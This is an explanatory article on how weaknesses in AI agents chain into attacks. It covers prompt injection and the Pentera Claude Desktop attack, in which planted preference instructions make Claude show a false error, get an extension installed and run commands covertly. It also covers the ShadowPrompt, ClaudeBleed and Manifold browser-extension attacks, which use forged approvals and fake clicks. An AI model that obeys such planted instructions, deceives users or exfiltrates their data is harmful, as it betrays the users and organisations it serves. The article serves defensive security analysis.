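# How separate weaknesses in AI agents with account access and tools combine into larger attacks

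## How an AI assistant acquires accounts, settings, tools and a user's trust

An AI agent, or AI assistant, is a language model connected to tools and accounts. The model only produces text, by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far. Software around the model turns some of this output into actions, such as opening a file, sending an email or running a command. During 2025 and 2026, security researchers documented attacks on such products in which one weakness let the attacker exploit another. These attacks could allow a stranger to steal the victim's files or run commands on their computer.

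Most of the features that make an assistant useful also give attackers a place to begin an attack. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 128 papers on agent security and found a general trade-off between flexibility and safety. In a simple chatbot, harmful text enters only through what the user types. An agent may also read web pages and documents, keep a memory between sessions, and rely on tools written by other companies. An attacker can tamper with any of these.

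### One request from start to finish

Suppose a bookkeeper asks her AI assistant to "summarise my inbox and file the invoices". When she set up the assistant, she signed in and connected her work mailbox and the firm's shared drive. The mail provider then issued the assistant an access key, a secret string that it uses in place of her password. The mail server checks only the key, so it also accepts requests she never wanted the assistant to make.

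Before her sentence, the model receives the instructions that the assistant's maker wrote and any preferences she has saved, such as sorting invoices into folders by supplier. If the product stores these preferences with her account and copies them to every device signed in to it, they are synced settings. Other settings determine which tools are switched on and which actions the assistant can take without asking her.

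The model then produces a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names a tool (a function the agent can call) and supplies its inputs. Here the call is a search for unread mail. The software runs the search and adds the messages to the text that the model reads next. Strangers have now written part of the model's input, since anyone who knows the bookkeeper's address can email her. Further calls save the attachments, create the folders and perhaps send a reply to a supplier. An assistant may reach its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources. It may also accept skills, which are installable bundles of instructions and scripts that give an agent a new ability.

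Before some of these actions, the assistant shows an approval prompt asking her to confirm the step. She knows little beyond what the prompt displays, and it doesn't show the forty messages or the exact tool call. After the assistant has filed correctly for some weeks, she will probably click without reading. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026), an analysis from Microsoft, lists both delay and this approval fatigue as drawbacks of human sign-off.

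Four layers cover everything the request passed through.

| Layer | What it settles | In the inbox request | A possible weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | Who is acting | The sign-in and the keys to mailbox and drive | Someone else holds the login |
| Configuration | Standing settings and instructions | Filing preferences, the list of enabled tools | A changed preference reaches every device unnoticed |
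| Tools | What the agent can do | Reading mail, saving files, sending replies | A tool reaches far more than the task needs |
| Interface | What the user sees and approves | The summary and the approval prompt | The prompt omits where a file is going |

The layers depend on one another. Whoever holds the login can usually edit the settings, and the settings may control whether a prompt appears at all. In the attack on Claude Desktop described in the next section, a stolen account led to commands running on the owner's computer. Goel describes a less visible dependence, which he calls ambient authority, in which a tool inherits whatever privileges are available where it runs, such as passwords stored on the same machine. He also describes company agents that work under a single company login with broad access. An employee can ask such an agent for documents they have no right to open, and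 so can anyone who has taken over the employee's account.

### Prompt injection

When the assistant starts filing, its model works from one long text containing the maker's instructions, the saved preferences, the bookkeeper's request and forty emails. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes this text as "glued together into a sequence of tokens". An order in an email sits in the same sequence as the bookkeeper's own order. Prompt injection is text from an attacker that a model follows as if it were a legitimate instruction. Willison, who coined the term, distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which someone tricks a model into producing content that its maker forbids. He warns that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as something that only embarrasses the model's vendor, and so leave their own users exposed.

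In direct prompt injection, the attacker can write into the agent's own input, for example by adding a line to the request. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in content that the model reads during its task, and so needs no access to the agent. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, where a job candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring system to approve it.

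Criminals are already trying prompt injection by email. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that Sublime Security, a security vendor, observed on 22 October 2026. The emails carried fake invoices for about $88,000, went mostly to financial controllers, and contained a second message that was invisible to people but readable by email agents. Earlier that month, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported a similar find by Barracuda, another vendor. These sightings do not establish how often agents complied.

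SQL injection looks like the same problem. An attacker types a database command into a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately, so that it never runs the data. David C argues that a language model has no separate input for data, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. He thinks there may never be a fix as complete as the one for SQL injection.

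Developers use role tags to mark whether text comes from the system, the user or a tool. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether a model's internal states reflect these tags. They wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained a classifier on the model's internal states, so it could learn only the effect of the tag. They then tagged text written in the style of a user as tool output. In three of the models, the style outweighed the tag, and the classifier still put the probability of user text at between 79% and 88%. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

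Models can confuse pasted text with a user's own words even when nobody is attacking them. Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, gave 20 models 300 editing tasks in which a user pastes a text and then types a stray remark underneath. Every model sometimes included the remark in the edited text, at rates from 7.7% to 66.7%. Markers around the pasted text cut the rate from 19.0% to 2.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 32.0% to 11.7% for GPT-5.6-sol. Adding an instruction to leave out anything outside the markers reduced both rates to zero. These results are encouraging, but the remarks contained no requests and nobody was trying to defeat the markers.

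Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, proved a limit on what better training can achieve. Take an internal signal from the model and guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely. The best possible guesser still errs at a rate of

½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of signals lie. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap, so at a TV of 0.9 the best guesser is wrong 5% of the time. At the input some overlap is certain, because the word "the" has the same numerical form in an order and in an invoice. Deeper in the model, where context has altered the signals, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not derive it, which is the natural place for a sceptic to push. They also argue that a finite amount of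 training cannot check the endless ways of encoding the same content. The conclusion concerns guarantees: nothing inside the shared pipeline can promise perfect separation. It puts no figure on how often attacks work, and it excludes systems in which outside software, beyond the model's control, authorises the tools.

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, modified the transformer, the standard design for language models, so that each token carries a label showing whether it came from the operator, the assistant, the user or an outside source. A learned adjustment then weakens the influence of outside text on what the assistant writes. Attack success fell to near zero on four test sets, with little loss of usefulness. The method depends on the application labeling everything correctly. And because outside text still has some influence, the theorem of Pant and colleagues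 probably still applies.

Attack success rates in products depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6, since replaced by newer models. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked. In a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and the breach rate by the 200th attempt was 78.6%, compared with 57.1% with safeguards. For an inbox, the rate after many attempts matters most because sending 200 emails costs almost nothing. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model was the company's most robust up to September on an external benchmark of indirect injection.

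### The confused deputy

An injected instruction would do little harm if the assistant had no powers of its own. With them, the assistant can become a confused deputy, an older security term for a program with legitimate authority that someone misleads into using it on their behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) introduced the term with an example from the computing company Tymshare. A compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. It also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler wiped out the billing records.

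Hardy insists that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it. It became dangerous later, when somebody granted it the extra permission. The compiler then had authority from both the user and the system, but no way to specify which it was using for a given file. His remedy was to replace file names with capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. A user could then direct the compiler's output only to files the user already had the right to write.

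The bookkeeper's assistant is in a similar position because it has her authority over her mailbox and drive, and its input includes text from strangers. The weakness is harder to fix in the assistant, because the compiler received the file name through a defined slot, while the assistant receives a stranger's instructions mixed in with the rest of the text it reads. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He advises developers to assume the worst case, in which an attacker can directly use every tool the model can call, and to limit the tools accordingly.

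### The lethal trifecta

Willison's lethal trifecta is the simplest example of a danger that exists only in combination. It consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The inbox assistant has all three because it reads a private mailbox, strangers can write to that mailbox, and it can send replies. If any one were missing, an attacker would have nothing worth stealing, no way to steer the model, or no way to get the data out.

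The last step is exfiltration, which means moving private data to a place the attacker can read. A web request is enough, as is an image that loads from the attacker's site or a link that the user clicks. Willison notes that vendors have usually responded to reported attacks by closing the channel used, but no vendor can do that for a user who combines tools from several makers. Sometimes a single tool has all the capabilities an attack needs. The MCP server of GitHub, a site where programmers store code, could read public issues that anyone may file, open private code, and publish changes that exposed that code.

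The trifecta covers only data theft. An assistant that cannot send data out could still delete the invoices or file a forged one where the firm will pay it.

### What makes an attack chain

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software flaws maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, describes two ways in which weaknesses combine. In CWE's *Chains and Composites*, a composite is a set of weaknesses that must all be present at once for an attack to work, so removing any one of them prevents it. The trifecta fits this definition. A chain is a sequence in which one weakness creates the conditions for the next. In CWE's example, a calculation overflows and produces too small a number, so the program reserves too little memory and then writes data past the end of it.

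For AI agents, an attack chain is a sequence of weaknesses in which each step gives the attacker what the next step needs. That might be a login, a place to plant text, control over a tool, or a user's click. "Weakness" here includes overly generous permissions and uninformative prompts, which a vendor may reasonably decline to call bugs. Goel makes the same observation about tool calls that are safe individually but unsafe in combination. In a small experiment with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, he ran one such scenario ten times without protection, and the agent behaved unsafely every time. He had designed the scenario to expose the risk, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use.

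Weaknesses form a chain when exploiting one helps an attacker exploit another. A single severe bug is therefore not a chain. If a flaw in the mail server let anyone read any mailbox, an attacker would need no other weakness to read them. Several bugs in one product don't necessarily form a chain either. Suppose the assistant's search tool crashes on long file names and its billing page shows customers the wrong currency. Exploiting the crash doesn't help an attacker reach anything on the billing page, so the two faults are about as harmful together as they are separately.

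An attack through the bookkeeper's inbox could chain several weaknesses together. An attacker who knows only her email address sends a message, and the mail filter lets it through to the model. The model follows the instructions in the message, so the attacker can influence its tool calls. The file tool can open the whole shared drive, not just the invoice folder, so the model can reach the firm's contracts. It attaches them to a reply, but the approval prompt mentions only the reply. When the bookkeeper approves it, the assistant sends the contracts to the attacker.

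The effect of fixing one weakness depends on which one it is. If the file tool were confined to the invoice folder, the attacker would still get invoices. A prompt that named the attachment might alert the bookkeeper. A better mail filter would stop this email, but the same text could arrive in a shared document. If the assistant could write only to addresses the bookkeeper had approved, it could not email the contracts to the attacker, but the model would still follow a stranger's instructions and could misfile or delete what it found.

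## Claude Desktop: from a stolen account to commands on the owner's computer

Claude Desktop is Anthropic's application for using its Claude models on a personal computer, and it can connect to tools that act on that computer. In *AI Double Agent*, Avraham and Spektor describe how they used a stolen Claude account to run commands on its owner's computer (remote code execution). Both work for Pentera, which sells software for testing corporate defences and so has a commercial interest in such findings. They reported the attack to Anthropic in November 2025 and published it in mid-2026.

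### From an inbox to the assistant's settings

The two researchers were originally testing a different company's product, a platform that gathers customers' email into one interface. According to the web version of Pentera's report, they got in by exploiting the platform's authentication flow, the steps it uses to check who is signing in. They could then read thousands of real users' live inboxes.

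An attacker who controls someone's inbox can often get into that person's other accounts, because many services send sign-in links and password resets by email. Avraham and Spektor looked for a service where access to an account would lead to access to its owner's computer, and chose Claude. The attacker can sign in to the owner's Claude account by requesting a sign-in link and clicking it.

The account had a field called Personal Preferences, where users describe the tone they like and how they work. The field syncs across the user's apps, and Claude receives its text in every conversation. The researchers used the website to add their own instructions to the field, encoded so that a person or a security tool checking it would see a meaningless block of characters. The next time the owner opened Claude Desktop, the instructions were already there, and the app gave no warning.

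Pentera put its instructions in the place reserved for the owner's standing instructions, whereas the stranger in the bookkeeper example sent them in an email, which the model should treat as material to work on. Pentera's attack is direct prompt injection by someone using the owner's login, and a model that obeys has not mistaken outside text for the user's. Only the content could make the model suspicious, since few people save encoded instructions to run commands.

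### Two routes to a command

The planted instructions told Claude to check quietly which tools it had. Avraham and Spektor wanted one that could run commands, such as Desktop Commander, an extension that gives Claude access to the computer's command line.

If the owner had already installed Desktop Commander, Claude ran the attacker's command in the background while it answered the owner's question. Avraham and Spektor say this route needs "zero additional user interaction" once the owner opens the app and types a message.

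If the extension was missing, Claude asked the user to install it. In the demonstration, the user asked an ordinary question about creating a user on claude.ai. Claude replied with a false error message that included an error code, a link and steps for installing Desktop Commander. The user installed it and told Claude to try again. Claude then found the extension and ran commands that listed the files in the user's home folder and showed which account was logged in.

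The false error is a form of phishing, in which an attacker poses as someone the victim trusts. The usual advice to check who sent a message and whether the software is genuine doesn't help here, because the message did come from Claude and Desktop Commander is a real product with its own install page. The app includes a directory of extensions that Anthropic has reviewed and that users can install with one click. A review can catch malicious extensions, but this attack needs only a legitimate one that runs commands.

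The altered preference also gives the attacker persistence, meaning access that survives restarts and attempts at repair. In Pentera's test, Claude contacted the researchers' server during every interaction and ran whatever commands it found there. The researchers could change those commands without accessing the Claude account again.

Because the instructions are stored with the account, cleaning the computer doesn't remove them. If the owner deletes Desktop Commander, the false error can reappear in the next conversation. If the owner buys a new laptop and signs in, the preference arrives with the other settings. A new password might lock the attacker out of the account, but the text would stay in the field. Avraham and Spektor do not report trying any of these repairs, so this is an inference from how the product stores preferences. The attacker's commands run only when the owner uses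 Claude, and clearing the field stops them, unless an earlier command installed something more durable.

### What the demonstration leaves open

Avraham and Spektor show that the chain can work, but they don't report the model version, number of trials or success rate. These omissions matter because injection success rates vary so much between models and settings. Anthropic has released five new versions of Opus, one of its main model lines, since November 2025. The published attack may fail against today's models or need only small changes to work.

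They also never mention approval prompts. The Model Context Protocol documentation, which uses Claude Desktop as its example, says that Claude asks the user to approve every file operation it performs through the Filesystem Server extension. If Desktop Commander worked the same way, the owner would have seen a request to run a command that nobody had asked for. Perhaps the test user had already told Claude to stop asking, in which case the claim of zero interaction would hold only for owners who had turned approval off. Or perhaps someone clicked "allow" during the demonstration, in which case the claim would not hold at all.

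An approval prompt might not have stopped a more patient attacker. Oasis Security's *PromptFiction* describes a separate flaw in Claude Desktop, where the injected instruction told Claude to do nothing at first. When the user later asked for a short program, Claude added a hidden connection to the attacker's machine as it wrote the file. The user approved writing the file because they had asked for it. Oasis notes that whether Claude asks for approval depends on the configuration. A saved preference would suit this method well because it is present in every conversation, so the instruction could stay inactive until the user made a suitable request.

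### When Claude refused

*ToolJack* (2026), by the AI security company Preamble, describes a test in which an attacker controlled everything Claude saw in the browser but still could not make it run a command. A Preamble researcher ran the test on three of their own devices. The attack starts with a malicious program already running under the victim's user account on their computer. The program steals a session token, a string that proves the user has signed in.

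Claude Desktop exchanges messages with Claude's browser extension through a relay server. The relay checked which user was connecting but not which device, so a token from one computer also worked for the user's other devices. Nothing in a message proved that it came from the real browser, so the attacker's program could take the extension's place and answer Claude's requests. In one test, the victim had four tabs open, but Claude reported only two, both invented by the attacker. When Claude asked for the text of a page, the attacker supplied text under the name of a trusted website.

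The researcher then planted instructions in these false pages, refining them over 14 variants. Early variants openly gave orders to AI agents. Later ones hid the orders from human readers or disguised the attacker's server as part of a website's routine traffic analysis. Claude refused to run the commands every time. It noticed orders addressed to AI systems and writing that did not fit the supposed website, and it sometimes searched the web to check a claim.

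The false content still reached the user in Claude's summaries and recommendations, with no sign that anything was wrong. That would be enough for an attacker who wanted a manager to act on invented earnings figures.

Pentera's researchers controlled far less of Claude's input than Preamble's did, yet Claude ran Pentera's commands. This is probably because Pentera put its instructions in the owner's preferences, which Claude is supposed to follow. Preamble's instructions came from web pages, and developers train models to distrust instructions found there. If this explanation is right, training a model to distrust outside content gives little protection against an attacker who can write as the owner.

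However, the comparison is loose because the tests may have used different models. Placing the same text in both positions would settle the matter, but neither team did this. Preamble also warns that Claude's blocking of its limited set of attempts doesn't prove that Claude would block every other one.

### Removing one weakness at a time

The Pentera attack depends on five conditions. The table considers each in turn, assuming that the other four stay as they were.

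| Condition removed | What the attacker loses | What the attacker keeps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control of the inbox is enough to enter the Claude account | The Claude account and the route to the computer | The inboxes, and other services that accept sign-in links or resets by email |
| A changed preference reaches the computer unchecked | The automatic route from the website to the desktop app | Past conversations, connected online services and paid usage |
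| Claude has a tool that runs commands, or the owner can add one | Direct commands on the computer | Influence over Claude's answers, and its remaining tools |
| Commands run without a clear approval prompt | Silent execution | The chance to persuade the owner to approve |
| The model follows the planted preference | Commands and the false error | The account, and further attempts with different wording |

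A stronger login would have stopped Pentera's researchers, as long as the second proof of identity did not also arrive by email. But it would not stop a thief with stolen session data, who can enter an account without logging in. eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Are Hijacking Claude Accounts and Burning Through Paid Usage* reports that Claude subscribers noticed unexplained activity on their accounts. Anthropic blamed infostealers, malicious programs that copy passwords and session data from a computer.

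If Claude required a new login by email before saving a change to the synced preference, an attacker who reads the owner's email would pass that check. A confirmation on the owner's computer would work better, because the attacker does not yet control that computer. The app could show the new text and wait for the owner to accept it before using it there. The attacker would still hold the account, but could get no further unless the owner accepted the change by mistake.

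Organisations on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans can already limit which desktop extensions their members install. Leaving Desktop Commander off the allowed list would block the false-error route, but Anthropic warns that the list doesn't protect against someone altering an extension's files after installation. Even without any tool that runs commands, Claude could show the account owner a false error that links to malware. A tool that only reads and writes files also carries some risk, since Oasis turned an ordinary file write into a way to run code.

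Separate limits apply to connectors, which link Claude to online services such as email. Anthropic lets an organisation's owners set each type of action to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", and members cannot override the choice. If the owners blocked sending email, a thief with a member's Claude account could not use Claude to send messages in that member's name. These limits reduce the harm an attacker can do with a stolen account, even if the attacker never reaches the computer.

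If Claude refused to follow the planted preference, it would stop both routes, but the attacker could keep rewriting the preference. Only the owner would be likely to notice, and only if Claude mentioned what it had refused.

### What the computer added to a stolen account

One objection is that a stolen account is already a full compromise, so the later steps hardly matter. The thief can read the owner's mail and private conversations with Claude, and use any service the owner has connected. This objection has grown stronger since 2025 because accounts now give access to more. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), from July organisations could let Claude send email and edit files in Microsoft 365, and in November US subscribers could link their bank accounts so that Claude could show balances and spending.

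The computer holds data that is in neither the inbox nor the account. For a software developer, Avraham and Spektor list keys to company servers, credentials for cloud services, source code, and a command history that includes the names of internal machines. For other staff, they list saved passwords, internal documents and open browser sessions. An open session is especially useful to a thief because the owner has already passed the login, including any second check. The thief can also use the owner's workplace chat to write to colleagues, who have little reason to doubt the sender.

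The researchers describe these as possible consequences and do not report carrying any of them out. Still, running commands on a work computer gives an attacker much more than reading one person's mail, because it can expose the employer's systems, including ones that don't accept password resets by email. The difference would be much smaller for an owner who keeps everything online and nothing valuable on the laptop.

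The same objection holds in Preamble's case because, unlike Pentera's researchers, Preamble's attacker starts with a program running on the victim's computer. Preamble concedes that such an attacker can already record keystrokes and read files. Feeding Claude false web pages is a new way to mislead the user, but it gives the attacker little extra access to the computer.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic told Pentera that the attack was outside the scope of its vulnerability programme. In its threat model, which sets out the attacks a product must withstand, Anthropic treats preferences, skills and MCP connectors as features that can run code through Claude Desktop. It accepted that someone could manipulate them to run arbitrary code, but called this "expected functionality rather than a security vulnerability in our infrastructure". It added that improvements in line with Pentera's recommendations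 were "already on our roadmap". In the replies that Pentera quotes, Anthropic does not name a feature or give a date.

Cyber Security News' *AI Double Agent Attack Turns Claude Desktop to Execute Remote Code* reports that Anthropic also pointed to its login and session controls and stressed that the attack requires a compromised account. The article gives no source for Anthropic's response.

Anthropic has a good case for its position. People save preferences so that Claude will follow them, and they install Desktop Commander so that Claude can run commands. The original break-in was at another company's email platform. Any assistant that obeys its account holder will tend to obey a thief with the same login. The attack doesn't come from a single faulty line of code, and Avraham and Spektor themselves call the features involved "design choices, not bugs".

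Anthropic has rejected other reports of attacks that require an earlier compromise. It classified ToolJack as "Informative" because the attacker must already have a program on the computer. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) describes a similar response to the security company Armadin. Armadin found a way to gain full control inside part of the isolated environment of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, and to remove its network restrictions. Anthropic did not consider this a security issue because the attacker first needed to run code on the computer.

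These precedents support Anthropic less than they seem to. Preamble and Armadin assumed the attacker was already on the computer, whereas Pentera's attack is what got the attacker onto it. A feature can also work as intended and still be unsafe when combined with others, like the compiler in Hardy's example that overwrote the billing file. Someone who types a preference into a website would not expect it to run commands on a laptop, and Claude Desktop gave the owner no chance to object.

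Since June 2026, Anthropic has let administrators of Team and Enterprise plans require members to verify a device before using it to control Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on another computer. The check is optional and doesn't cover preferences, but it suggests Anthropic thinks an account login alone should not always be enough to control a computer.

Anthropic also fixed the flaw that Oasis reported, in which a link could open Claude Desktop and submit a prompt without the user pressing "send". Claude Desktop now waits for the user to send the prompt. The attacker didn't need access to the victim's account, which might explain why Anthropic decided differently in this case. But LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes an attack that began with a calendar event, and Anthropic decided not to fix that one at the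 time. Whether an attacker already has account access therefore doesn't fully explain which flaws Anthropic fixes.

Anthropic has good grounds for saying that Pentera found no conventional software bug, but there is still a strong case for changing the design so that owners must confirm preference changes on the device. Owners would see the prompt only when their preferences changed, so it would be little trouble, and it would interrupt the attack before the planted text reached the desktop app.

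### What has changed since the report

The preferences field is now called "Instructions for Claude". According to Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features*, its contents apply to all conversations on the user's account. Anthropic's release notes from November 2025 to 12 November 2026 don't mention an extra login for changing these instructions or an alert when they change. Anthropic may have added either without announcing it, but it has not publicly linked any release to the roadmap it described to Pentera.

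Most of the relevant controls that Anthropic announced are for organisations. In August 2026 it gave Enterprise plans an optional scan for malicious content in outside skills and plugins, and in November it added a security centre. Organisations also have a wider version of the setting that Pentera exploited. Anthropic's *Set organization instructions* explains that owners of a Team or Enterprise plan can write instructions that Claude follows in every member's conversations. Someone who stole an owner's account might therefore be able to add instructions to all of those conversations by changing one setting, although Pentera did not test this.

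Avraham and Spektor wrote their report before Anthropic released Cowork in January 2026. In a closing note, they say Cowork makes the attack easier because the attacker no longer needs to look for a command tool or trick the owner into installing one, but they don't describe a test of this. Cowork can work directly with files on the owner's computer, and in March Anthropic began giving some subscribers the option to let Claude click and type on their screens without any setup. An attacker who could steer these features would have less need for Desktop Commander.

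Other parts of the design make the attack harder. At launch, Cowork ran in a virtual machine, a simulated computer kept apart from the real one. A command run there does not automatically run on the owner's computer, though it may still affect files the owner has shared with Cowork. For online work, Anthropic uses an isolated, temporary cloud environment. DZone reported in mid-2026 that ordinary chats and Cowork kept separate instructions that did not sync, so an altered chat preference would not have reached Cowork.

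That separation may not have lasted, because in September 2026 Anthropic began making Cowork's abilities available from every conversation. If the account's instructions now also apply when Claude uses those abilities, a planted preference could reach a more capable agent than the one Pentera attacked, and the isolated environment would be the main remaining barrier. *ThisBash Escape* (Weizman, November 2026) describes another path from a Claude account to its owner's computer, through Claude Dispatch, a feature that Anthropic is retiring.

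## Claude in the browser: web pages and extensions that pass as the user

Pentera's researchers had to get into a Claude account before they could change its synced preferences. An attacker can skip that step if Claude treats the attacker's message as coming from the signed-in owner. Between December 2025 and November 2026, four security companies reported ways for a website or browser extension to send such messages.

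Most of the attacks used Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's extension for the Chrome browser. Claude runs in a sidebar and can open and read pages, click and type, using any account the user is signed in to. Anthropic took the extension out of beta in August 2026 and offers it on all paid plans, according to GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026).

### How a browser keeps websites apart

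A web page's origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port used to load it. Browsers enforce a same-origin policy, which stops a script from one origin from reading pages from another, so a games site in one tab cannot read a bank statement in the next. The addresses claude.ai and a-cdn.claude.ai have different origins, even though Anthropic owns the whole domain.

A browser extension is a small program that the user adds to the browser. It can run its own scripts inside web pages, which is how an ad blocker removes ads. It can also receive messages from web pages, and it lists the sites that may contact it.

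Claude in Chrome can read a message on one site and fill in a form on another, so that it can help users with tasks that span several sites. The same-origin policy still restricts ordinary scripts from reading other sites' data, but anyone who can instruct Claude can get around it. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, told Forkast that browsers with built-in agents "dismantle that security boundary".

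### ShadowPrompt: any website could instruct Claude

In March 2026 the security company Koi published ShadowPrompt, an attack that let any website send instructions to the Claude in Chrome extension as if the user had typed them. The extension had more than 3 million users. The attack was zero-click, since the victim only had to visit the attacker's page.

The extension accepted a type of message that Anthropic had created for its new-user demonstration. The message contained a prompt, which the extension passed to Claude as the user's own request. The extension accepted these messages from any subdomain of claude.ai, so an attacker only needed to run a script on one of them.

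Koi found a flaw on a-cdn.claude.ai, where an outside supplier, Arkose Labs, hosted its CAPTCHA (a test that distinguishes people from automated programs). The current version's address included a version number, so Koi tried earlier numbers until it found an old version still online. That version accepted messages from any website and treated their text as web code. An attacker could include a script in a message, and the browser would run it as part of a-cdn.claude.ai. This kind of flaw is called cross-site scripting.

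The attacker's page combined the two weaknesses by loading the old CAPTCHA in an invisible frame and sending it a script, which then sent a prompt to the extension. In Koi's demonstration, a malicious page stole a token that gave lasting access to the victim's Gmail, Google Drive and contacts. Koi says the attacker could also have sent email as the victim and exported their chats with AI models. Koi doesn't report any real victims.

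Koi reported the problem to Anthropic on 26 December 2025, and Anthropic confirmed it the next day. On 15 January 2026, Anthropic changed the extension to accept messages only from the exact domain claude.ai. It closed the report on 27 January but reopened it two days later because people with older versions of the extension were still exposed to the CAPTCHA flaw. Arkose Labs fixed that flaw on 19 February.

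Either fix breaks this chain, but if only Arkose Labs had acted, an attacker could have looked for a similar flaw on another claude.ai subdomain. Anthropic's fix made all those subdomains useless for the attack, but only for people who had updated. With both fixes in place, the extension still passed messages from claude.ai itself to Claude as the user's requests.

### ClaudeBleed: the right page, the wrong sender

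An origin identifies the page a script runs in, but not who put the script there. Another extension can run a script inside the claude.ai page, and any message from that script has the correct origin.

LayerX reported this weakness to Anthropic on 27 April 2026 and named it ClaudeBleed. LayerX's test extension ran a script as part of the claude.ai page and sent the same type of message that Koi had used. LayerX says the extension had no permissions, which is slightly misleading because an extension must still declare that it runs on claude.ai. The Hacker News (2026) advises users to review every extension that can read or change data on that site, which should reveal an extension like this one.

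LayerX's extension used Claude to share a Google Drive file with an outsider, send an email and copy code from a private GitHub repository. It also had Claude email a summary of the user's last five messages to an outside address and then delete the sent email.

Claude asked for confirmation before sensitive actions. LayerX's script repeatedly sent "Yes, proceed" until Claude continued, even when Claude had asked for a more specific answer. The confirmation was an ordinary message in a conversation the attacker could already write to, and nothing tied it to a particular action.

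Some requests still failed, such as sharing a company's Drive files outside the company. LayerX then altered the page Claude was viewing, removing words such as "private" and renaming the "Share" button "Request feedback". Claude clicked the renamed button and shared the file. LayerX doesn't explain how its script reached the Google Drive page. An extension with access to that page could click the "Share" button itself, so tricking Claude into clicking it may add less to the attack than it seems to.

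The attack relied on design weaknesses that depended on one another. LayerX says it needed no chain of vulnerabilities, which is fair if "vulnerability" means a conventional bug. Because the extension didn't check the sender, the attacker could write prompts as the user, including the user's approvals. If Claude had required a click outside the conversation for each approval, the attacker could still have asked it to summarise pages or mislead the user, but could not have approved sending an email.

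Anthropic replied on 28 April that someone had already reported the issue and that a coming release would remove the message handler. According to LayerX, version 1.0.70, released on 6 May, kept the handler and added approval requests in Claude's side panel. The approval requests were an improvement because a script in a web page cannot click buttons in the side panel.

LayerX still found two ways around the fix. Claude in Chrome asks for approval by default ("Ask before acting"), but people who don't want repeated interruptions can switch to "Act without asking". In that mode, the new approval requests did not stop the attack. LayerX could also open another side panel that behaved as if "Act without asking" were on, even when the user had chosen "Ask before acting". SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability in Claude Extension for Chrome Exposes AI Agent to Takeover* also describes the fix as partial,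 because the extension still trusted a command's origin without checking which script had sent it.

LayerX recommended signed messages, a list of trusted extensions, and single-use approvals that each cover one action. Signed messages would help only if other scripts in the page couldn't access the signing key, which is hard to ensure when the attacker's script runs as part of the same page.

### Manifold Security's forged clicks

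Until May, outside scripts could send Claude any text. Anthropic then also limited them to starting one of nine fixed tasks. Three were practice prompts for new users, three used DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow, and three read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar.

The extension started a task when someone clicked a particular button on claude.ai. Browsers mark each click as real or script-generated, but the extension never checked the mark, so another extension could create the button, choose a task and fake the click. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security showed this with a few lines of code typed into the browser's developer console, and Manifold published the finding in July 2026.

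Manifold scored the flaw using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10 and reflects how easily someone can exploit a flaw and how much harm it can do. In "Ask before acting" mode, the fake click opened the task, but the user still had to approve it before Claude read anything, and Manifold scored this case 7.7, or "high". In "Act without asking" mode, the task ran immediately, and the score rose to 9.6, or "critical". The faulty code was the same in both cases, and the difference came from a setting that many people would regard as a convenience.

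The higher score may overstate what an attacker gains from this flaw alone. The attacker can't choose the wording of the task, and LayerX had found that a web page can't see what happens in Claude's side panel. So a fake click could make Claude read the user's mail without showing it to the attacker. The flaw is more worrying when combined with prompt injection. According to TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript*, one of the tasks has Claude look through Gmail for promotional messages and click their unsubscribe links. An attacker could send the victim an email written to mislead Claude during that task, then trigger the task with a fake click. Manifold did not report testing this, and it would work only if the email deceived Claude.

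Manifold also found that the side panel looked in its own web address for an instruction to skip permission checks. If it found one, the panel began acting without asking and only then displayed a red warning banner. Manifold found no way for an outsider to set this address, so an attacker would need another bug to exploit the weakness. LayerX had reported opening a panel without approvals in version 1.0.70, but Manifold began with version 1.0.72, so Anthropic may have closed LayerX's route between the two.

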